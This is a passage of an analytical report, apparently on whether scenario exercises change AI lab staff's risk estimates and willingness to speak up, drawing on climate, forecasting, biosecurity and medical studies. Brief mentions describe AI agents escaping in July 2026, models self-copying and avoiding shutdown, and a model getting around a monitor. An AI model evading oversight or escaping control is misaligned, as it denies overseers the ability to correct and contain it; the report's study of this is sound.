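These participants worked alone, without discussion or role-play. In the World Climate sessions, where people negotiated face to face, those who gained more urgency or hope also tended to report a larger gain in their intention to act. Gains in knowledge were not linked to gains in intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people mainly need more information. They may be right, but someone who leaves a session enthusiastic might give higher answers to all the questions about feelings and plans, whether or not they later act.

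### People who already know the arguments

The average results hide big differences between newcomers and people who know the subject. The Harvard attendees divided like this, leaving out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
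| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 42 people in the bottom two rows are the most like lab staff. Their average estimate rose by little more than one percentage point.

Two of the ten experts moved down, which is far too few to show that experts generally become less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments. That is possible, but the two could easily have just changed their minds about which box to tick.

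The gradient across the whole audience is harder to dismiss. The groups began with similar estimates, so the well-informed weren't simply more worried already. However, attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard many surprising things might have decided that they used to know "a little", while someone who had heard nothing new would be more likely to claim expertise, and that alone would produce some of the pattern.

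Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided this by asking about familiarity first. In the science funding experiment, people with low familiarity moved 0.32 standard deviations towards supporting more funding, compared with readers, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero. The effect on closeness was also larger for people with low familiarity (0.55, against 0.16 for everyone else). In the satellite experiment, the estimated effects were again larger for less familiar people, but the difference was statistically clear only in the comparison with the group that wrote about something unrelated.

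The World Climate study sorted people into thirds by their first score. Urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 among the least concerned third, an effect size of 0.86. Among the most concerned third it went from 0.88 to 0.87, a change small enough to be chance. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attributed this to a ceiling effect, in which people who start near the top of a scale have little room to go up.

That is probably part of it, but the most concerned people still had some room to score higher. Another cause is regression to the mean. Some people who score very low on a survey are having an unusually indifferent day, and they will tend to score higher the next time even if nothing happens to change their views. Some of the highest scorers will tend to score lower. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the large gain among the lowest scorers came from the role-play. The average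 gain across all participants largely avoids this problem because the upward and downward shifts roughly cancel out.

Whether people change their estimates of risk may depend on how much they already know, not on how worried they are. At Harvard, attendees' familiarity with the subject significantly predicted whether their estimates would change, but their first estimates did not. If that holds elsewhere, an engineer who is already alarmed but has never thought through how a loss of control would happen could still change their estimate, and a well-read sceptic might be less likely to change theirs than an anxious newcomer.

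### Months of argument

An hour at Harvard might be too short to change an informed person's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave informed people much longer in a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over a year or two. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

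Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's beliefs in four months of discussion, even though the Institute paid participants extra for persuasive arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier to do when the answer won't be known until 2100.

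The format may also have been at fault. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants described hastily written notes, teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and waits of over a week for a reply. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Another reader said that about half of the experts had dropped out.

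The Institute fixed several of these problems in a second project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It chose 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it, mostly AI safety researchers or generalists familiar with the subject. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with one person from the other side, usually with a moderator present, and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

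The sceptics each spent two full working weeks on the exercise, and their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

Even the five-point fall had less to do with the debate than it seems. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) lists the reasons they gave. Three said that politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a less deadly AI takeover, and one gave no reason. If the Institute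 had surveyed them only at the start and the end, without asking why they changed their estimates, readers would probably have attributed the effect of the news to the debate.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would close only about 5% of the gap on average. But it fits another observation by Rosenberg and colleagues, that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said they would respond to real demonstrations. A scenario card describing an escape is still a theoretical argument, however vivid. The escape by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for.

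Informed people may still change their minds under other conditions. The Institute picked participants for the second project because they disagreed strongly, and nobody in either project acted out a scenario. Results are more mixed for scholars who have done joint research with their academic opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. But these scholars had new experimental results to react to, which aren't available for forecasts about 2100.

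It is also unclear who should have changed their estimates. The Institute has since scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that now have answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. People who forecast well in the short run were as worried about the long run as people who forecast badly. We therefore can't yet tell from the forecasting record whether an engineer who keeps the same estimate after an exercise is stubborn or right.

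### Does the change last?

This table sets the studies side by side. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | People | Format | Comparison group | Change | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooney-Varga and colleagues | 858 students, teachers and professionals | Climate role-play, up to 3 hours | None | Urgency +0.38 SD, intention +0.28 SD | Within days |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 members of the public | Talk and discussion, about an hour | None | Mean estimate +6 points | Straight after |
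| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 1,007 and 894 online volunteers | Writing a personal story with AI, 6–7 minutes | Two, randomly assigned | Closeness +0.36 to +0.90 SD, attitudes +0.10 to +0.67 SD | Straight after |
| Karger and colleagues | 169 experts and superforecasters | Written debate, 4 months | None | Very little | End of debate |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 22 people chosen for disagreeing | Reading, debate and calls, 8 weeks | None | Medians 0.10% to 0.12% and 25% to 20% | End of project |

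None of the studies in the table followed up with participants a few months later. The only randomised experiments used the shortest activities and surveyed participants soonest afterwards, so the best evidence that an exercise can change beliefs doesn't show how long the change lasts.

In a later interview study of World Climate, participants said they had acted on a stronger sense of what they could achieve, for example by urging other people to act on climate change, according to the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* identifies them as high school and college students. If they remembered correctly, some of the effect lasted after the exercise ended. But people who agree to an interview about an exercise have probably enjoyed it, and without similar students who never played, it is hard to know what they would have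 done anyway.

The clearest report of a lasting change is about conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a conversation with an AI model "durably and substantially" lowered people's belief in one. The model answered each person's own reasons with evidence. This suggests that one short session can have a lasting effect on a firmly held belief. The effect may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe, because there are usually plenty of facts against a conspiracy theory, while informed people still disagree about which facts bear on extinction. Most exercises also give everyone the same scenario, but in the debrief the facilitator could ask each player what they still find unconvincing, and someone knowledgeable could try to answer.

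Following people for longer makes it harder to tell whether an exercise changed their beliefs, because other events can change them too. Suppose a lab had surveyed its staff in June 2026, run an exercise the next day and surveyed them again in August. OpenAI's breach and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement would both have come between the surveys, and either could easily have had more influence than an afternoon of role-play.

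The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI, which could show how much people's views change without any exercise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following individuals in this way may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave for the first time, about AI's impact on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). In the next wave, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). If experts' answers to a question like that typically drift by five points in a year, a three-point change among lab staff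 six months after an exercise would be very weak evidence that the exercise had an effect.

### What this means for people inside a lab

Many staff at frontier labs already discuss these scenarios with colleagues, so the well-informed people in these studies are the best guide to how they would respond. An exercise would probably move researchers' average risk estimate by a few percentage points at most, and might leave it unchanged or even lower it. This is an extrapolation from 42 people at a book talk, some online volunteers who knew about science funding, and two groups of forecasters. A role-play among colleagues who build these systems might have a different effect.

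Labs also employ recruiters, lawyers, salespeople and new graduates, some of whom may know no more than the Harvard newcomers did. Suppose 100 employees take part: 30 newcomers whose estimates rise by 12 points and 70 experienced staff whose estimates rise by 1. The average rise is 4.3 points, and the company could truthfully report that the exercise made its staff more worried. But more than four-fifths of that rise would come from the newcomers. If the experienced staff decide when a model is ready, the people with the most influence over the risk would have barely changed their minds.

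Exercises for experienced staff may work better if they use material that counts as evidence. World Climate has an advantage over AI exercises here because its computer model closely reproduces historical climate data and players can change its assumptions. When a delegate's pledge leads to three degrees of warming, the delegate learns something about the climate, whereas an engineer learns much less about AI from a facilitator's ruling. Scenarios built from the lab's own records would narrow this difference, as long as they include incidents where the safeguards worked. A sceptical engineer who sees a real log of a model getting around a monitor has reason to raise their risk estimate, and a worried engineer who sees that the monitor caught the model has reason to lower theirs.

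## What do biosecurity exercises show?

Governments and scientists have held exercises on epidemics and biological attacks for more than twenty years, so we can see what some of them led to. The famous ones got powerful people's attention, but it is hard to identify a decision they changed. Discussions with working scientists are a closer parallel to an exercise at an AI lab. Most of those scientists had hardly thought about how someone might misuse their research, and nobody seems to have checked whether they worked differently afterwards.

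### Three exercises for people at the top

Dark Winter ran for two days in June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. The players acted as the National Security Council, the president's main security advisers, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president. According to *Dark Winter*, a timeline in The Vindicator, doctors had confirmed 24 cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City when the council first met. The players assumed that a terrorist had released the virus but didn't know how it had spread. The president ordered faster vaccine production and vaccination for people who had been near the first victims.

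In a simulated smallpox attack, vaccine ran short and the players began to argue over who should get it. Frank Keating, the real governor of Oklahoma, said that governors would not let Washington "make our states leper colonies". CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* summarises the lessons that the organisers, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, published in 2002. They warned about the vaccine shortage, and also that federal and state authorities may want different things and that leaders need the public's trust because they can't force a whole country to cooperate.

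Inglesby directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security when it ran Clade X, a day-long exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. According to the center's *Clade X*, ten prominent people played government leaders in a series of security council meetings. Most were former senior officials, and one was a serving congresswoman. Inglesby told HeraldNet that the exercise was meant to "provide experiential learning" for new decision-makers in the Trump administration. In January 2019 he led another session at CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials.

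The organisers called for a stronger public health system, a plan for using all of the country's healthcare resources in a pandemic, and an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) published these recommendations on the day of the exercise and planned to summarise the players' unscripted discussions in the following weeks, so the players' decisions can't have influenced them much. The recommendations may still be good, but the exercise served mainly to present them.

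The World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation co-hosted the third exercise, Event 201, in New York on 18 October 2019. Fifteen leaders from business, government, public health and civil society acted as an emergency board during an outbreak of a fictional coronavirus. Diplomatic Courier lists their four problems as medical countermeasures, trade and travel, the economy, and communication with the public. In seven recommendations, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) announced on 17 January, the organisers asked for far more cooperation between governments, international organisations and companies.

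By then a real coronavirus was spreading, which gave people a much stronger reason than a role-play to take pandemics more seriously that spring. It is therefore practically impossible to isolate the effect of Event 201. Eric Toner, one of the organisers, told Contagion that the centre's exercises are "primarily educational tools", which is probably a fair description.

### Did Dark Winter change US policy?

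The best evidence that Dark Winter mattered is that Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for a briefing. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a paper by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando about the treaty that bans biological weapons, mentions American laws that followed in 2001 and 2002 and set conditions on how people could handle dangerous agents. By the end of 2001 the government had also ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American, which the players in the exercise had lacked.

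However, Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, reports that relatively few people heard about the exercise at first, and that most of those who did were not very alarmed. The tapes of the exercise were the same in September as in July, but terrorists had since killed thousands of people, and soon afterwards someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists. The government had also ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine in 2000, before Dark Winter took place.

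The attacks probably created the demand for action, and Dark Winter gave officials a detailed picture of one threat to act on. If so, the exercise may have made smallpox a higher priority, which would be a real effect but a much smaller one than changing US policy on biological weapons. Showing even that would require evidence that officials made a particular choice because of the exercise, and Cheney's request shows only that he was interested.

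An exercise at an AI lab might likewise seem to achieve nothing until a real incident reminds people of it. For example, a team that had discussed whom to call about an escaped model could find the answer useful a year later.

### Lessons that Britain did not act on

Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal held in 2016 for a deadly flu pandemic, revealed weaknesses in the UK's preparedness and response. According to its final report, they were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

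The government then did too little about the Cygnus recommendations. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* summarises the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that the government put Brexit ahead of carrying them out. In 2018 and 2019 in particular, officials were busy planning for shortages of medicine, food and fuel if Britain left the EU without a deal. They could have believed a pandemic was possible and still put off preparing for one, because Brexit was more urgent and had a fixed date. An AI team is in a similar position before a launch.

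Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* reports that the Inquiry heard central government had kept the exercise's lessons from local government. Councils therefore had no chance to fix their own weaknesses, whatever ministers were doing.

Another weakness of Cygnus was that it rehearsed a flu pandemic, and the next pandemic was Covid. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports criticism of the government for relying on a flu plan early in its response to Covid. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted that reliance. The government already relied on flu planning before Cygnus, but practising a plan can make people more attached to it. Similarly, a lab that rehearsed only the theft of a model might be slower to recognise a model that was causing trouble from inside the lab.

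The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) has a section on the value of pandemic exercises, followed by one called "A lack of action". The Inquiry recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each government would publish its findings, lessons and recommendations within three months, and a plan with specific steps within six. All the reports would go into one online archive. An AI company could copy most of this, at least for its own staff.

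### How people judge health exercises

Smaller health exercises are much more common than exercises like Dark Winter, and researchers have studied them more systematically. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, which concerns the response to a mass-casualty terrorist attack, describes two benefits organisers hope for: staff learn the emergency plans by practising them, and the organisation finds gaps in its planning, training and resources.

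There is little good evidence on how to achieve either. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) screened 353 search results and 86 studies from a 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues, and found only 15 studies that met its criteria. One of these drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises that RAND researchers had developed with American health departments. Its data came from participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms, debriefs and after-action reports, which organisers write to record what went well and badly. These sources all cover the exercise itself, so they can't show how a department coped with the next real outbreak.

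Participants usually like the exercises. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of those in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed afterwards that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". They may have been right if they had learned whom to call, but nobody bought equipment or rewrote a plan during the exercise. Cygnus was valuable largely because it showed that the UK was not prepared. Organisers who judged exercises by whether participants felt better prepared would tend to prefer reassuring ones.

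*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, provides evidence a little closer to real performance. Countries that had taken part in regional exercises said these had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But this is self-reported, and countries that organise exercises may be better prepared anyway. Participants also gave the exercises their lowest rating for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons for holding them.

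Evidence on preparedness still rarely comes from real emergencies. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026) looked at public documents about health emergencies in Europe. Of 21 pieces of evidence on exercises and learning, 7 came from completed exercises and only 1 from a real event. This is partly unavoidable because severe epidemics are rare. But health agencies eventually face ordinary outbreaks that they can compare with their exercises, and AI labs can do the same with small incidents.

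### Asking scientists about misuse

Between October 2004 and May 2005, Malcolm Dando, who works on peace studies at the University of Bradford, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, held 25 seminars at universities, all but one in the UK. They used departments' existing weekly slots for research talks (Dando and Rappert, 2005, *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*). Staff were generally expected to attend these talks, so the audience wasn't limited to people who already cared about biological weapons. But departments had to agree to host a seminar, and the organisers had approached 85 of them.

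Dando and Rappert mostly asked questions instead of lecturing. They showed scientists slides describing real experiments or proposed rules, then asked whether an experiment should have been done, whether its results should have appeared in a journal or a popular magazine, and whether a national committee that reviewed risky projects would be helpful or dangerous. They kept their own opinions out of the discussion as far as they could and pressed the scientists to explain their reasons.

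These seminars weren't quite participatory futures exercises, because nobody acted out a future. But participants had to take a position in front of colleagues on decisions like those they made at work, so the seminars are closer to an exercise for lab engineers than scenarios about advising a fictional president are.

The main example was an Australian experiment, published in 2001, that had unexpectedly made a mouse virus more dangerous. Biosecurity experts discussed it constantly, but in most of the groups fewer than 10% of the scientists had heard of it. Participants showed little sign of seeing biological weapons as a substantial threat, thinking that research like theirs added to it, or being familiar with the treaty. Across 24 British seminars, only 19 people brought up any outside information about misuse or biological weapons, and three of them got it wrong.

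### "Someone else will do it"

The scientists overwhelmingly defended both doing and publishing the experiments. Their most common argument against reviewing projects in advance was that someone else would do the work anyway. One said that stopping research once the idea was out was "almost like trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning".

They also argued that a national review committee couldn't judge future misuse objectively and would slow down useful research while terrorists ignored it. Many thought British scientists already had too many rules. Others pointed out that people can't develop defences against a danger they don't know about. Scientists also spoke frankly about money. When Dando and Rappert repeated an earlier remark that the rule was now "publicise or perish", everyone in the room agreed.

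Some of these arguments are good, such as the point that somebody who wants to build a weapon won't submit the project to a committee. But the argument from inevitability is weaker than the scientists thought. Even if someone would have done an experiment eventually, a two-year delay might be long enough to develop a vaccine. Which experiments happen first also depends on who pays for them, and Dando and Rappert pointed out that governments had recently put a lot of money into likely weapon agents while many tropical diseases got little.

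The scientists' claims also conflicted with one another. Some said there was no point in restricting publication because everyone with the right skills would soon know how to do an experiment. Others said publishing was safe because experiments are so hard to repeat from a journal article.

When Dando and Rappert showed a slide that directly attacked the idea of inevitability, discussion tended to stop. It went much better when they first asked what people meant and came back to the point later, for example when someone mentioned funding. A facilitator at an AI lab who answers "another company will build it" with a prepared rebuttal may also stop the discussion.

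### Who answered differently?

The project grew to 51 seminars with about 1,500 participants in six countries. The American groups are the most relevant to AI labs. Nearly all of their organisations received biodefence research funding, and several people in a typical session knew about biosecurity policy. Yet Rappert and colleagues found that American participants responded much as participants elsewhere did. Knowing more about the debate didn't seem to make them much more willing to accept limits on their work. The groups may also have differed in other ways, including in how much they stood to lose from new rules.

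The South African groups were much more polarised. Two of the seven were overwhelmingly in favour of the proposed policies and three were overwhelmingly against. Participants in five of the seven groups questioned the organisers' motives, partly because some saw bioterrorism as an American preoccupation. AI staff who see catastrophic risk as the preoccupation of one social circle might be similarly suspicious of an outside facilitator.

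The biggest exception was a seminar of mostly first-year biology students, who leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. Perhaps they hadn't yet learned the profession's usual answers, had no grants to protect, or didn't know how hard the rules would be to apply, but one seminar isn't enough to determine which. The organisers learned from it that they had designed their questions to challenge experienced scientists, and that many of the questions had little relevance for a group that already wanted more control.

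Rappert and colleagues also turned the seminar into a role-play and tried it on 22 people at an American university. The 11 roles included an eminent professor, a police officer and a Greenpeace scientist. One senior scientist remarked that people think of their own views as average, and that playing a role makes them realise how differently others think. But graduate students found it hard to assert themselves in front of confident faculty members, even when playing a role. A lab that wants to hear from junior engineers may therefore need to do more than assign them the role of chief executive.

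Some players also disliked arguing for views they didn't hold, so the organisers changed the instructions to let them add their own opinion. This makes the exercise more honest, but may also make it less persuasive if acting out a position helps persuade people.

### Did anyone work differently afterwards?

Rappert and colleagues concluded that their seminars were an effective way of raising awareness. In one sense they must have been, since people who had never heard of the mousepox experiment spent part of an hour discussing it. But the researchers report no surveys before and after the seminars, and no later check on what participants remembered or did, so we don't know whether anyone went back and reconsidered a project.

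University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research* lists the project's two aims as informing researchers about the debates and getting them to discuss proposed policies. Changing researchers' conduct wasn't a stated aim. Rappert and colleagues distinguish between getting well-meaning scientists to recognise a danger and getting them to change their actions, and they expected recognition to be much easier to achieve.

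A survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science comes closer to measuring behaviour. *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (National Research Council, 2009) asked life scientists what they had done as well as what they thought about "dual use" research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Some said they had already changed how they worked because they were worried about misuse, so concern can plausibly affect what scientists do. The survey doesn't show whether a seminar would have that effect, because it didn't compare people who had attended one with similar people who hadn't.

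Dando later put the total at more than 2,500 people in 13 countries, in a CV on the website of the WFCC, a federation of microbe collections. With few exceptions, practising scientists had still hardly thought about the problem. In *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion*, Millett, Dando and Shang (2024) still described awareness as low and efforts to teach the subject as fragmented. Low awareness doesn't show that the seminars failed, because 2,500 people are a tiny share of the world's life scientists. But if the participants went on to educate their colleagues, they didn't do it on a noticeable scale.

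More recent courses leave the same gap. Whitby et al. (2024) argue that their teaching helps learners think critically about security and dual use, and they consider how this might change professional practice. However, they are educators assessing their own approach, and learners who think clearly about misuse in a classroom may still publish their research without withholding anything.

### How far does this apply to AI labs?

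The life scientists and AI lab staff are most alike in what they say about competition. "Someone else will do the experiment" is nearly the same argument as "a more careless lab will build it". But most of the life scientists used it when they already saw little danger, whereas many AI lab staff use it while believing that the danger is enormous. The scientists could also learn something new from the seminars, which would be harder for frontier lab staff who already discuss such scenarios.

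The big policy exercises are a worse guide to exercises for engineers because, as in RAND's AI exercises, participants practise a government's job. They may be a better guide to exercises for AI executives, particularly Event 201, which included business leaders. But those players were cooperating against a virus, while executives of competing AI companies would have to consider whether a rival would benefit from their caution.

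Competition makes a company less likely to act on a lesson when doing so is expensive. A lab that delays a model might lose customers to its competitors, a risk that a government doesn't face when it buys vaccine. Cygnus shows that a public body without competitors can also set lessons aside and keep them from people who need them. But a public inquiry eventually asked the British government what it had done, while a company that ignored a private exercise might never have to explain itself to anyone outside.

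The hazards also differ. Smallpox has killed a vast number of people, so the players in Dark Winter could argue about the response without first being convinced that an outbreak would be terrible. In an exercise about losing control of an AI system, some players may think the central event couldn't happen. Facilitators also have less evidence for deciding what happens next. This advantage of biosecurity exercises is easy to exaggerate, since the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warns that even the inputs for modelling Clade X were fictional.

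The scientists knew that viruses kill people, but they doubted that their own experiments made an attack more likely or that holding back would help. An engineer who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe can have the same doubts about a model. A more frightening scenario wouldn't resolve these doubts for either of them.

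## Do exercises make people readier to speak up or blow the whistle?

Practice can teach people how to raise a concern, but it is much less clear that they then do so at work. Nearly all the trials come from medicine, and most measure what people do in a simulation. AI lab staff also have reasons to stay quiet, such as the risk of losing their job or stock, and no exercise can remove these.

### What people say they would do

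In an experiment at VU University in Amsterdam, a stern experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a study of sensory deprivation. He said that earlier participants had panicked, that some had hallucinated, and that he had carried on when two asked him to stop. He now wanted to repeat the study on students. Each student had to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects.

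He then left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a mailbox and a stack of forms. Anyone who thought the sensory deprivation study was unethical could use a form to report it anonymously to the university's research committee. The students didn't know that the study was invented.

Another 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Actually did it |
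|---|---|---|
| Go along with the request | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse, without reporting it | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report it to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Predicted and actual reporting differed by 55 percentage points, a very large intention-behaviour gap. The predictions came from different students at the same university, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

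An engineer who says "I'd go to the regulator" in a tabletop exercise is in much the same position as the students who made predictions. The engineer may sincerely believe it, but risks nothing by saying it. A role-play in which the engineer has to tell a manager face to face is closer to the real decision, though everyone still knows it is a game.

The experiment doesn't show how many AI lab staff would stay silent. The students had a few minutes and nobody to consult, while an engineer could think for a week and ask a colleague. But the students also risked almost nothing and had an anonymous form within reach.

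Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had also written the message. A facilitator who counted only open objections would have missed those nine. People who seem to go along with a decision at a lab may likewise report it later.

Research on employees also suggests caution about stated intentions. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled results from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they had. An exercise that improved one of these features might therefore change survey answers more than behaviour. However, they found only two studies that linked people's intentions to actual reports, so most of the comparison is between different people in different studies.

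For *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company and said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case. People with a real case were about 8 percentage points less likely to have reported it for each extra point of fear on a five-point scale. The relationship was about a quarter as strong among those who imagined one.

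So people may underrate how much fear will affect them when the decision is real. But the scoring alone could make fear look more important in real cases, because Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and real silence as 1, while people imagining a case could choose any number from 1 to 5. When Oelrich compared only the people who had answered "very likely" or "very unlikely", most of the difference disappeared.

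### Practising on a senior doctor

Hospitals simulate emergencies in which an actor playing a senior colleague makes a dangerous mistake, and researchers record whether the participant objects. AI companies could test behaviour the same way.

Some of this training uses the two-challenge rule, under which someone whose objection isn't properly answered has to raise it again. In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to trainee anaesthetists and found that they spoke up more in a later simulation. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that the researchers had expected much higher scores, because the trainees knew they would have opportunities to practise speaking up.

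*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a trial of a 50-minute workshop for fully qualified anaesthetists in Boston. The participants were already attending a mandatory course on managing crises. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them something to challenge. The two groups did not differ significantly in speaking up in any of the three cases. Only a quarter of participants challenged the fellow anaesthetist.

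These studies differed in both participants and design. Trainees may have fewer settled habits to overcome. Pian-Smith and colleagues also ran a pre/post study, so some of the gain could have come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, or from getting used to the simulator. The randomized comparison in Boston largely avoids that problem, but it was small. If the workshop had raised the share who spoke up from 25% to 40%, a trial of that size would have missed the improvement about three times in four.

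Training also helped in a better-controlled comparison, *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017). Trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had learned only general teamwork. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result from Weiss and colleagues, whose assertiveness training helped both trainee doctors and anaesthesia nurses more than team training alone did. But simulation-based teaching made no difference to maternity nurses' speaking-up scores in a randomised trial, *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018).

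The successes suggest that people need to practise objecting. A catastrophe exercise where engineers play governments negotiating is at best more like general teamwork training. If trainees do learn more easily, a new graduate at an AI lab may benefit more than a research lead who has spent ten years developing a way of handling disagreements.

### When people don't see the problem

*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (2024) studied 52 respiratory therapy students at two Canadian schools and, unusually, tested them again months later. All had classroom teaching and simulations with actors, and about half also practised in a computer simulation.

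In the first test, a senior anaesthetist kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient got worse. To succeed, a student had to object clearly three times. Among students with usable results, 78% of those who had the extra practice succeeded, compared with 70% of the others. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The difference between the schools was much larger, at 95% versus 60%. One instructor at the more successful school had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of their course. The researchers learned this only when they asked staff to explain the result, so this explanation is a promising guess. It fits the idea that a respected senior person's influence over two years can have more effect than an hour-long simulation.

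In the second test, a doctor broke the rules of sterility in increasingly obvious ways and finally reused a line taken from a rubbish bin. Of the 25 returning students who had spoken up in the first test, 9 stayed silent this time. Some of the silent students had looked straight at the doctor but insisted in the debrief that they hadn't noticed anything wrong, although they knew the rules once somebody pointed out the mistake.

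The participants may have missed the problem because they were concentrating on the ventilator they had to check. An engineer busy preparing a model for launch could overlook an odd test result for the same reason. Most AI exercises put the alarming fact on a card and read it aloud, so participants get no practice at noticing it. A facilitator could instead put it on page six of an ordinary test report.

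### Does any of it reach the workplace?

Reviews of this research are not very encouraging. O'Donovan and McAuliffe covered 14 healthcare programmes and found mixed results. Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found that most were inconclusive. The vast majority of those studies measured either people's perceptions or their behaviour in a classroom or simulator.

Chen, Wu and Kang (2023) found more positive results in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*. Across 11 studies, training significantly improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour, but not their attitudes or confidence. People who hope to change behaviour by changing minds first would expect nearly the opposite.

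A few studies have looked at behaviour outside the simulator. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a programme by Shapiro and colleagues that used short videos to teach clinicians how to confront unprofessional colleagues. Reports of unprofessional behaviour then increased over three years. Staff may have become readier to report, but behaviour could have got worse, or the reporting system could have become better known. At a single AI lab, serious reports would be so rare that even a real increase in staff's readiness to report would be hard to detect.

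Knowing how to report a problem doesn't necessarily make people less afraid to do it. In a programme for medical students that Jones and colleagues describe, the share who knew how to report mistreatment by staff rose from 67% to almost 100%, but fear of reprisals remained a major concern.

### A team where it is safe to object

In 1999, Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a belief, shared by the members of a team, that they can safely take risks with one another. These risks include admitting a mistake, asking a basic question and telling the boss that a launch should wait. Because psychological safety grows out of how a team's members treat each other, an engineer may speak freely in one team and keep quiet in the next.

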